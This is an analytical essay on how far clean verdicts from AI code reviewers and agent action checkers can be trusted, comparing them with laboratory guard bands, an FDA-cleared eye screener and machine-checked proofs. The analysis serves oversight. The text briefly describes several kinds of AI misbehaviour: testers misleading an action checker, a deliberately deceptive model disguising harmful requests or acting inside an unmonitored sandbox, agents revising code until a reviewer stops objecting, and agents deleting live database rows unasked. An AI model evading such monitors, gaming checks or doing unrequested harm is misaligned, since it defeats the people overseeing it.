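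In a hypothetical example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes, which include 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent would then contain the remaining 40 percent of harmful changes, so even before any review, their incident rate would be about one fourteenth of the flagged group's.

RADAR's cut-offs are stricter than that. If the safest half of all changes caused only 2 percent of incidents, that half would have about one forty-ninth the incident rate of the other half. An AI reviewer that received only those safer changes and approved all of them could then produce almost the same result as RADAR. Nobody outside Meta knows what share of incidents the safest half really causes. The ratio would be much the same whether or not the reviewer is excellent.

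The AI reviewer also does some of the selecting, since it turns away any change outside the safe categories. It may be good at recognising that a change only adds logging but poor at finding a subtle bug in a change to business logic. A company that let the same reviewer approve all its code would be relying on the reviewer's ability to find such bugs, which RADAR's record hardly tests.

The comparison also depends on how many changes RADAR handles, so RADAR can look better without any change becoming safer. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which half have a 0.1 percent chance of causing an incident and half have a 1.9 percent chance. If RADAR handles 1,000 of the safer ones, their incident rate is one eleventh of the rate for everything else. If it handles all 5,000, the ratio falls to one nineteenth, because only the riskier changes remain in the comparison group.

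The denominator is also a problem, because Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, and it merged only 62 percent of them. Some of the rest may have merged after a human review, while others may never have merged and so couldn't cause an incident. If every revert and incident came from the changes RADAR merged itself, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would be a little over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. This is the largest possible correction, and the corrected rates are still good, but they are more relevant to someone who wants to know what happens when no person reviews the code.

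Meta also relaxed one of its cut-offs from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making the outcomes worse. But they report the same two ratios only for all changes combined, not separately for before and after the switch, so the totals could hide a later rise in incidents. They also give the current approval rate, about 60 percent of eligible changes, but not the earlier one.

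A footnote provides the closest thing to a direct comparison with human review. Experts at Meta reviewed the incidents by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, skipping human review did no harm in those cases. But the experts already knew the outcomes, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of the other weaknesses and say explicitly that their safety comparison is not a causal estimate. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the mix of eligible changes shifted as the company added new sources. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a change as a precaution. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure. Meta also keeps most of its code in one place, runs extensive automated tests, and releases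 changes gradually, which could catch or contain faults that would do real damage elsewhere.

RADAR reportedly cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". Since a time can't fall by more than 100 percent, this probably means that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 percent.

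A better test of the reviewer would send a random sample of the changes RADAR was about to merge to human reviewers instead, and compare the outcomes. The organisation that has nearly switched off the risk score for bots could also supply useful evidence, because the score filters out fewer changes before its AI reviewer sees them. However, the published results combine its data with those of the other organisations.

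Meta can still reasonably claim that the changes RADAR lets through cause few incidents compared with the rest of its code. A manager deciding whether to keep the system may not need to know which part of it accounts for this result. The most useful number for that decision would be the actual incident rate among the changes RADAR merged, which would be close to a false omission rate for the whole process, counting only faults serious enough to cause an incident. But Meta published only ratios, and PyTorch can't assume that GreenLight will match them, especially as RADAR excludes open-source code.

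### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Action checkers produce far more clean verdicts than code reviewers do, and their published results also have selection problems. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, the checker examined 720 and approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

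The 99 percent approval rate depends on which actions reach the checker. If OpenAI tightened the sandbox so that another 720 harmless actions needed approval, and the checker passed them all, the rate would rise to 99.5 percent without any improvement in the checker. Trębacz and colleagues also measured a 99.1 percent approval rate on a separate sample of requests that users had already approved. That rate shows how rarely the checker blocks requests that users would approve, but the sample leaves out the requests that users refused, where a wrong approval would matter most.

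Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. By contrast, it reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that people object more when they have something to think about. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, while a prompt usually concerns a routine command, so the two rates should differ even for a user who reads everything.

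The 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is much better evidence, because it planted a command that they should have refused. People are also asked about only some commands. Half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off altogether. Those users are never asked about the commands they would have approved most readily, or about the dangerous ones their rules let through.

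Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions with auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

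Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If its systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions. The result would reverse in this way if auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. There's no particular reason to think they were, but the published figures don't rule it out.

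Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Someone doing delicate work on a live database may have preferred to approve each command herself, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. But auto mode lets Claude work for longer, so a session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

The grading could favour auto mode for a different reason. When Anthropic's checker missed a dangerous action in earlier tests, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would record the harm as requested by the user, and the 2.4 percent would not count the miss. Having people grade a sample of the sessions would show whether this happened.

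### Who should sign off?

OpenAI warns against treating either of its reviewers as a guarantee. In a talk published in November 2025, Trębacz said people were starting to rely on the code reviewer and might take its thumbs-up to mean that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI was tracking how many issues still got through, and she said the problem was not yet prominent. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. But they give no figures, and the models that wrote the code were improving over the same period.

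Approval from OpenAI's action checker means, at most, that the request looked acceptable as presented. Testers found ways to mislead the checker into approving commands, and OpenAI warns against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do the damage inside the sandbox, which the checker doesn't monitor.

The case for human approval is that a person can answer for the decision afterwards and may know what the change was supposed to achieve. This holds even if people catch no more bugs than an AI reviewer. Anthropic advises companies to leave most of the bug-hunting to the AI so that engineers can judge whether a change does what they intended and whether the risk is acceptable. But a required approval can become a formality. If an engineer has thirty pull requests to review before lunch, each will be recorded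 as approved by a person, even though she may have read very little.

Anthropic said in March that its engineers' code output had grown by 200 percent in a year, and that developers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, calls the queue of pull requests the new constraint on software teams. Supporters of automated sign-off argue that if most changes in the queue are harmless, letting an AI reviewer approve them should leave people more time to review the rest.

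The argument for AI approval is strongest for agents' actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that constant prompts harm security because users respond by turning off the protections, writing very broad exceptions or approving commands they don't understand. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. Anthropic found similar rules among its users, and its auto mode now ignores the broadest ones so that the commands still reach the checker. For routine commands, then, the realistic alternative to an AI checker is often a distracted person or no check at all, and the AI checker seems clearly better than either.

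For code, the argument is weaker. Meta hopes RADAR will shift engineers' attention to riskier changes, but its results don't show whether they reviewed those changes any more carefully. They may have used the saved time to write more code. Engineers also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it, so they learn less when reviews are skipped, and incident rates won't reflect that for a while. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable so far, since the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect this may change as RADAR takes on more.

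Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks and AI reviews with human approval that depends on the risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). The team aims to minimize human review time without increasing the number of reverts or incidents, Wang writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026).

That is a sensible target, but it's hard to tell when a team has cut human review too far. A team that averages two incidents a month will have three or more in about one month out of three by chance alone. If cutting human review raised the average from two to three, the team could need many months to be sure, and by then it would probably have changed its models and rules. Rare disasters are even less likely to show up before then.

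The companies mostly agree that an AI reviewer should have less authority when the stakes are higher. Meta has its exclusions and cut-offs, GitHub offers limits by file path, and Anthropic still tells users to check high-stakes production changes themselves. Risky changes are still hard to recognise in advance. When Anthropic launched its code reviewer, it described a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken the service's login system. The AI reviewer caught the problem, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have. A company that sorted changes by how risky they looked might have let that one skip human review.

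## Three fields that fix in advance what a pass means

A company that merges code on a clean verdict usually learns afterwards how much it could rely on that verdict. In laboratory testing, some medical screening and machine-checked proof, people decide what a pass will mean before anyone runs the test.

### Laboratories and the guard band

Suppose a water company asks a laboratory whether a sample contains more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and the laboratory measures 9.8. No measurement is exact, so the true figure could be above 10.

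ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a *decision rule*, which describes how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it declares a pass or a fail. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains how to choose one. Unless the specification already contains a rule, the laboratory must agree on one with the customer before measuring anything. The same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another, so if they chose it afterwards, either side could pick the rule that gave the result it wanted.

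The simplest rule passes any reading within the limit. Suppose the laboratory's measurements are accurate to within 1 microgram 95 percent of the time, and its errors follow a normal distribution. A reading of 9.8 then leaves about a 34 percent chance that the true figure is above 10. At a reading of exactly 10, the chance is 50 percent.

To reduce this risk, the laboratory can add a *guard band*, a safety margin between the legal limit and the highest reading that it will accept. For the water sample, the common choices work out like this:

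| Guard band | Highest reading that passes | Largest chance that a passed sample is over the limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.00 | 50% |
| 0.83 | 9.17 | under 5% |
| 1.00 | 9.00 | under 2.5% |
| 1.50 | 8.50 | under 0.16% |

The last column applies to a sample that only just passes, so most passed samples are safer. A guard band also makes more good samples fail. Water that really contains 9.5 micrograms would pass 84 percent of the time with no guard band, but only 16 percent with a guard band of 1 microgram. AI reviewers face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

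A guard band can also protect against wrong accusations. Anti-doping laboratories add theirs above the limit so that they rarely accuse an innocent athlete. A code reviewer that holds back doubtful comments protects the developer similarly. With the invented figures used earlier, a reviewer following OpenAI's formula would leave out a suspicion with up to a 38 percent chance of being right, which is close to having no guard band. A laboratory's customer might accept such a rule, but would know about it beforehand. ILAC reasons that customers bear the risk of a wrong pass because they specify the rule. The owner of a pull request also bears that risk, but the vendor has usually chosen the threshold.

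Laboratories can also report more than two results. With a guard band of 1 microgram, a reading of 9.3 would be a "conditional pass", within the limit but too close to it for confidence. A reading of 10.4 would be a "conditional fail". The electronics company Rohde & Schwarz uses both of these alongside pass and fail (*Decision Rule for making Statements of Conformity*, 2021).

ILAC distinguishes two kinds of risk. *Global risk* is the average chance that an accepted item is bad, which is the same as the false omission rate. *Specific risk* is the chance that a particular item is bad, given its own reading. An instrument can pass under a rule that keeps the global risk at 2 percent and still have a specific risk close to 50 percent. Similarly, if a reviewer's clean verdicts are wrong 1.9 percent of the time on average, its clean verdict on the login change may still have had close to a 50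 percent chance of being wrong.

A decision rule covers only measurement errors, so a guard band won't help if somebody filled the bottle from the wrong tap. The percentages also depend on the laboratory knowing its measurement uncertainty. Meta's RADAR uses a minimum confidence score, which resembles a guard band but sets no known limit on the risk without a measured error rate.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

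Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can prevent loss of sight. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that screens for the condition without a clinician reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye and send them to the software, which returns a result.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision, which describes the trial. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They were at least 22 years old, had no eye symptoms, and had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The camera operators had no experience photographing eyes and got four hours of training, so the trial tested the system with the kind of people who would use it.

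A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same eyes. Three expert readers who didn't know the AI's results graded the images on an established severity scale, and the majority decided the grade. The trial had set targets of 85 percent for *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients the system catches, and 82.5 percent for *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears.

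Of the 819 people with usable results from both the AI and the experts, 198 had the disease. IDx-DR caught 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The 95 percent interval for sensitivity starts at 81.9 percent, so the true figure could be below the target. The FDA's summary also reports a sensitivity of 80.7 percent under the pessimistic assumption that all 35 people without a completed expert grading had the disease.

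A patient with a clean result needs a different figure, the chance that the result is wrong. In the trial, IDx-DR gave 581 negative results and 25 were wrong, a false omission rate of 4.3 percent. The trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, so most clinics would probably see fewer cases and fewer wrong negatives. In a clinic where 10 percent of patients had the disease, the earlier formula gives a rate of about 1.5 percent.

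A negative result from IDx-DR reads "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months" (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018), so a patient can correctly receive one and still have mild retinopathy. "More than mild" meant level 35 or above on the severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina. IDx-DR caught every patient at level 43 or above, so the cases it missed were among the less advanced.

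The FDA's warnings further limit what the result covers. IDx-DR doesn't look for glaucoma or any other eye disease, and patients still need to see an eye specialist about those. It is not for people already diagnosed with retinopathy, and it works with only one model of camera. The trial included no children.

If the images are too poor, the system returns no result, and the clinic must retest the patient at once or refer her to a specialist. In the trial, the disease was about as common among people with such images as among everyone else. Ten of the 38 had it, and treating the lack of a result as a negative would have missed them all.

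The instruction to screen again after a year is part of the safety case, because retinopathy progresses slowly and a later test gives another chance to catch it, when it may be easier to see. A retest on the same day would mostly repeat the first test's mistakes, as would a second Copilot review of unchanged code. When 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times, 23 of them got the same result in every usable run.

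The FDA also required a protocol that defines how large a software change must be before the company needs to submit the product again. According to Innolitics, the company reran the test on data from the original trial for a version that the agency cleared in 2022, and found a sensitivity of 87.7 percent. Reusing old data lets a company check that an update hasn't made the system worse without running a new trial. But developers who repeatedly test against the same patients may end up tuning the software to them.

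Systems that clear images without a radiologist have spread more slowly in chest radiology. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal. Recent American products do less. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a tool that marks suspected abnormalities. Aidoc's First Read drafts whole reports, but it was still investigational in late November, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). In breast screening, a September certification lets Vara's system report normal examinations in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026).

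When a system that reports only normal images wrongly flags one for disease, the image goes to a radiologist, who can correct the mistake, but when it wrongly clears an image, nobody looks again until the next examination. Its buyers should therefore care most about the false omission rate. So should a company that lets an AI reviewer merge clean pull requests and sends the rest to people.

### What a proof checker accepts

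A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. A pass means that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. The reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so the method suits proofs written by AI.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines what those proofs establish.

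The project started from the libraries' existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Theorem's software combines the library and its test into one compiled program, then automatically generates a formal statement that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof, and a checker called Rocq accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the software generates a new statement for the repaired version. An AI could make a program crash-proof by removing most of what it does, so the project penalised repairs and audited them.

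The proof establishes that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without any invalid memory access or failed internal check. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because a program that fails once in a million trials on average could still pass three million in a row. The work also exposed bugs that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to find.

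The claim also covers only programs that run one task at a time on a RISC-V processor, and only the way the fuzz test uses the library. Lim and colleagues show what this leaves out with a small example library that lets programs open a block of data, read pieces of it and close it. The library's fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. A proof that this never crashes would be correct, but it wouldn't cover programs that read more than once.

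But suppose another program opens 64 bytes of data, reads 40 bytes, and then reads 40 more. The library checks each request against the full 64 bytes instead of the bytes that remain, so it allows the second read when only 24 are left. That read runs 16 bytes past the end, which could crash the program or expose private data. The theorem is still true because it is about a program that reads only once.

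Lim and colleagues also compared the fuzz tests for 29 of the real libraries with the full list of functions each library offers. On average, the tests called 22.1 percent of the functions. That understates how much code the proofs cover, since one function can run a lot of code inside the library. But for most of these libraries, "verified" applies to a small part of what a user might call. The team wrote broader tests that reach 89.3 percent of the functions and allow any legal order of calls, and found new bugs by running them. Nobody has yet proved the corresponding theorems, which will be harder because the library's state can change with every call.

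The gap would be wider if the specification itself were wrong. Suppose the login project proves that no session accepts another password after five wrong ones. An attacker could make five guesses, open a new session and make five more. The proof would be valid, but the owner wanted a limit per account.

AI systems can introduce such errors when they write the specification as well as the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example in which an AI had to formalise a deliberately false claim: if 3 to the power *x* is 5, then 3 to the power (*x* + 2) is 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI specified that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies the first condition, so the theorem could never be false, and a checker would accept a proof of it. They also cite tests in which leading models' formal descriptions of real software scored near 100 percent for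 correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the code.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the example is easy to check. Theorem's method avoids one part of the problem by having software produce the statement from the compiled program, so Claude can't misdescribe the code or choose an easier theorem. But humans still chose the fuzz test, and they only wanted to find crashes.

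The assumptions can fail too. The proofs for the 123 libraries rely on a formal model of the processor and operating system, on Rocq and on the computer that runs it. A post on kirancodes.me describes a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, another proof checker. Fuzzing then found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code whose correctness the proof assumed.

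To know what "verified" means, a reader therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions. This can be much less work than reading the proof, which is typically about 600,000 lines long for one of these programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), in which AI agents verified a small operating system, used a Rocq command to list every definition that the theorems' meaning depends on. If those definitions are right, the reader doesn't have to trust most of the proof's lines.

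Other theorems can support stronger claims. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, as part of the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to its published specification. That is a claim about what the code does, whereas for most of the 123 libraries, the proof shows mainly that a test of the library doesn't crash. Keles complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people use "formally verified" for very different things.

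### How the three compare

| | Laboratory pass with a guard band | IDx-DR negative | Machine-checked proof for a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The stated results, against a named specification | More than mild retinopathy, in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis | One compiled program, on every input under 64 megabytes |
| Stated error | Up to 2.5% for an item that just passes | 12.6% of cases missed; 4.3% of negatives wrong in the trial | None, if the assumptions hold; no figure for the chance that they don't |
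| Expiry | Describes the item when measured; the customer decides when to test again | 12 months | Any change to the program |
| Who answers for a mistake | The laboratory for its work; the customer for the risk in the agreed rule | The company for the device's performance; the physician for advising the patient | Whoever chose the theorem or relied on it for more than it states |

The last row is the least settled. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to authorise particular staff to make statements of conformity, so a customer has someone to ask. The FDA expects physicians to review IDx-DR's results and advise patients, but permission to sell a device doesn't determine who pays when a negative result is wrong. A proof checker that accepts a valid proof of a badly chosen theorem has worked correctly, and the user has no one to complain to unless someone took responsibility for choosing the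 theorem.

The fields also differ in how reliable a pass is when someone is trying to get one. Lead in water and damage to a retina don't adapt to the test, so past error rates remain a fair guide while conditions stay the same. But a developer or an AI agent can revise code until the reviewer stops objecting. Of the three, only the proof would withstand this, because it covers every input, however many attempts the author needed. To get an undeserved pass, the author would have to change the theorem, so someone else should choose it.

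### What a code reviewer could adopt

Several of these features don't depend on knowing how accurate the reviewer is. Before the review starts, a vendor could let the owner set the threshold for reporting suspicions, with a stricter one for the login folder than for documentation. The reviewer could then return something like a conditional pass when it can't settle a suspicion. In the earlier example, a month's reviews left 40 pull requests with unreported suspicions, about 12 of them justified. Under this rule, the owner would get 40 conditional passes and could ask someone to look at those first.

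A review that fails to finish could be treated like an unreadable retinal image and require a retest. Anthropic's reviewer currently returns the same neutral result whether or not the review finishes. Every verdict could lapse when the code changes, as Copilot's approvals already do. Vendors could also keep a fixed set of test cases, rerun it before each new model is released, and decide in advance how large a drop in performance would stop the release. They would need to hide some cases from the developers and replace them from time to time.

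For a few narrow rules, a project could use proof alongside the AI reviewer. "No account accepts a sixth guess after five wrong passwords" is precise enough to prove, at least for a simple login system. The owner would still need to decide whether the rule is right and what should happen after a password reset.

An error rate that customers can rely on is much harder to copy. IDx-DR checks for one disease, with one camera, in one kind of patient, and the definition of a case stayed the same between the original trial and the 2022 retest. An AI code reviewer has to look for any fault in any program, and its miss rate changes with each new model and differs between public and private code. A single advertised figure would therefore soon be out of date and wrong for many customers.

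The 12-month interval doesn't suit code review either. It is reasonable for retinopathy because doctors usually have time to catch a miss. But an attacker may exploit a faulty login page the day it goes live, so a promise to review the code again next year would do very little to protect the owner.

Some review work is stable enough for a real trial, such as checking the many similar changes that an AI agent makes under one of Meta's runbooks. A company could take 900 of those changes, as many as IDx-DR's trial had patients, and measure how often its reviewer clears a bad one. Collecting the changes might take less than a day, but the answer key would be expensive because several experienced engineers would have to examine every change, including those that looked harmless, without seeing the AI's verdict.

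## How to word a clean verdict and report the remaining risk

Few companies will pay several experts to examine every change in a full trial, but any company can estimate how many faults get through by having engineers re-examine a sample of the changes its AI reviewer cleared. It can also word its clean verdicts to claim no more than the evidence supports.

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025), a guide for companies that want to run a reviewer on their own servers, includes a typical bare verdict. Its prompt has the model end with "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", a short justification, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose the login change gets "patch is correct" with a score of 0.9. The owner may not learn which files the model skipped or how serious a fault had to be to make the patch "incorrect". He also doesn't know whether nine in ten such verdicts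 are right.

### A fuller statement for the login change

Here is what an invented product, Reviewer 3.2, could post instead:

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| What it examined | The 40 changed lines of login code in version a41c, and the four files that use them |
| Criteria | Version 6 of the project's security rules: no login without permission, no lockout of valid users, no exposed passwords. The reviewer reports any suspicion that it rates at 10 percent or more |
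| Reviewer | Reviewer 3.2, high effort, one run |
| What it did not examine | package.json and the library it updates. The reviewer did not run the code or look for missing tests |
| Conclusion | The reviewer found nothing to report under these criteria |
| Remaining risk | About 2.5 percent of the changes that this version clears contain a material fault (95 percent interval: 0.9 to 5.4 percent). This is an average for all changes, because the sample held too few login changes for a separate figure |
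| Validity | Ends when anyone edits the pull request or the rules. The risk figure covers Reviewer 3.2 only and expires on March 1, 2027 |

A clean verdict should state the reporting threshold alongside the criteria, because a clean result means little without it. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the standard for agreed-upon procedures, includes a model report in which an accountant compares 37 contracts with the amounts a company paid. The accountant reports that every payment was within $100 of the contract price, which is a narrower claim than saying every payment was correct.

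Someone on their thirtieth pull request of the day is unlikely to read seven clauses, so the first line could give the essentials: "No material fault found in 40 lines of login code. package.json not reviewed. About 1 in 40 verdicts like this misses a material fault." The IAASB allows a summary of findings if the report warns that the summary is no substitute for reading the whole report, but hurried readers will skip that warning too.

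Having software act on the clauses would be more reliable, and would give the owner some protection even if he read nothing. The software could cancel the approval when someone edits the code, as GitHub already does with Copilot's approvals, and require a person's approval for every file listed as not examined.

### "Looks good to me", rewritten three ways

Developers often approve a pull request with the words "looks good to me". As a report on agreed-upon procedures, that might become:

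> At the project owner's request, we carried out four checks on version a41c of the login code. First, we entered five wrong passwords for a test account and then the right one, which the service refused. Second, we searched the changed files for the project's 14 current passwords and keys and found none. Third, we started the project's 212 automated tests, of which 209 passed and 3 did not run. Fourth, we ran Reviewer 3.2 once on the 40 changed lines, and it returned no comments. The owner has agreed that these checks suit his purpose. We express no conclusion about whether the code is safe, and further checks might have found other problems.

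The only evidence this report needs is a record of each check and its result. The wording is difficult because the IAASB requires descriptions that readers can't interpret in different ways. It warns against "we certify" and "we have ensured", and against "test" or "examine" without details of what the practitioner did. Readers may also take "review" to mean limited assurance. "We reviewed the login code for security problems" would therefore fail, much like the IAASB's example of a bad description, which is about reviewing cost allocations to see if they are reasonable.

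A vendor could abuse this form by listing a few easy checks and disclaiming everything else. The IAASB guards against this by requiring practitioners to refuse work if they know that the procedures don't suit its purpose, for example because someone chose them to sway readers. Practitioners also remain responsible for findings that an expert helped to produce. In one model report, a translator helps with five foreign-language records, and the accountants state that this doesn't reduce their own responsibility. A team that relies on an AI reviewer could sign the same statement.

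A disclaimer is useful when it specifies what work remains. An owner who reads "The reviewer did not examine package.json" can ask someone to check that file, but "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify anything to check.

The limited assurance version reaches a conclusion:

> We read the 40 changed lines and the four files that use them, and we investigated every suspicion until we resolved it. We did not run the code or examine the updated library. This was much less work than reasonable assurance requires, so the assurance is substantially lower. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the changed lines break the project's security rules in any material respect.

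To support this claim, the team would need evidence that the search makes a meaningful difference, such as a measured miss rate on similar code. It would also need a record of how it resolved each suspicion, and someone to sign. The reviewer in the table above could not support this claim alone, because it drops any suspicion it rates below 10 percent.

The reasonable assurance version is the shortest and needs the most evidence:

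> In our opinion, version a41c of the login service complies, in all material respects, with the project's security rules.

This sentence also covers the library, so somebody has to examine it. They also have to run the service, try to break each rule, and find out whether the project's automated tests would catch a violation. The remaining risk must be acceptably low. Suppose the owner will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a material fault. If engineers re-examined 300 similar login changes that had passed the same checks and found no faults, the upper bound on that chance would still be 1 percent. They would need about 3,000 clean cases, or a proof of the most important rules. An AI reviewer can contribute to such an opinion, but its clean verdict is not nearly enough to support one.

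### Re-examining a sample of cleared changes

The most direct way to measure the remaining risk is to re-examine a random sample of the changes the reviewer cleared. Suppose Reviewer 3.2 cleared 3,400 changes in two months, and engineers re-examine 300 of them and find material faults in six. That is 2 percent, which suggests about 68 faulty changes among the 3,400. With only six found, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or roughly 25 to 146 faulty changes. Fixing the six would still leave about 62 among the 3,100 changes that nobody re-examined.

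The company should define a material fault before the engineers start. Otherwise, the engineers may argue about whether a fault is material based on how bad it makes the reviewer look. The company should also hide the clean verdicts from them, because people search less carefully when they believe an AI has found nothing. One way to do this is to mix the 300 changes with some that the reviewer flagged.

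Sampling shows how common faults are, but it is a poor way to catch a single disastrous one. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), if each item has a 10 percent chance of being inspected, auditors will almost certainly pick at least one of fifty bad items but have only a 10 percent chance of picking the bad item if there is just one. The sample of 300 would have about a 9 percent chance of including the one change that could bring down the company.

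The company can learn more about risky code by sampling it more heavily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking research done by AI, recommends choosing some audits at random or in fixed numbers from each part of the organisation, so that auditors can follow trends. If 25 percent of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 2 percent would fail, the same chance requires 228 audits.

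Suppose 400 of the 3,400 cleared changes affect logins or payments. An ordinary random sample of 300 would contain only about 35 of them. The company could instead sample 150 from this group and 150 from the other 3,000. If engineers found four faulty changes in the first sample and two in the second, the company would estimate about 51 faulty changes in total, 11 among the 400 and 40 among the 3,000. Applying the combined rate of six in 300 to all 3,400 changes would give 68, which is too high because the combined sample overrepresents the riskier login and payment changes.

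### When the engineers miss faults too

The engineers will also miss some faults. If they find only 80 percent of them, the company should divide its estimate by 0.8. The 2 percent estimate becomes 2.5 percent, or about 85 changes, and the interval becomes 0.9 to 5.4 percent, or roughly 31 to 183 changes. The statement for the login change uses these figures.

They may also call sound code faulty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that handles both errors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *r* is the share of changes that the engineers call faulty, *c* their catch rate and *w* the share of sound changes that they wrongly call faulty, then the true rate is:

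$$\frac{r - w}{c - w}$$

With *r* at 2 percent, *c* at 80 percent and no false alarms, this gives 2.5 percent. If the engineers wrongly report faults in 1 percent of sound changes, it gives 1.3 percent, about half as much. When faults are rare, a few false alarms therefore distort the estimate more than a fair number of misses. Another engineer can check six reported faults with little effort.

The catch rate must also be estimated. Suppose the company hid 50 known faults among the changes and the engineers found 40. Their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 90 percent, which would put the corrected estimate anywhere from 3.0 down to 2.2 percent. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and that of the main sample. The interval in the statement is a little too narrow because it treats the 80 percent catch rate as exact.

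A second AI reviewer could cheaply re-examine all 3,400 changes, but it may miss the same faults as the first. In Dong's tests, twenty readings by models from three families missed about half of the faulty programs. A company that relied on a second AI reviewer might report no faults in 300 changes because both reviewers had missed them.

To correct for the second AI reviewer's errors, people must first label a set of examples. Lee and colleagues ask when it would be better to use those labels to estimate the fault rate directly. By their formula, at a fault rate of 2 percent, the AI would have to judge more than 98 percent of both faulty and sound changes correctly before correcting its verdicts gave a more precise estimate. No code reviewer discussed so far is nearly that accurate, so when faults are rare, engineers should re-examine the changes themselves.

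The correction also assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rate on the new items as on the labelled ones. This assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well AI judges separated right from wrong answers, using a score that is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 on answers from another, Gemma 3. Error rates measured on Qwen 2.5's answers would have been far off for Gemma 3's.

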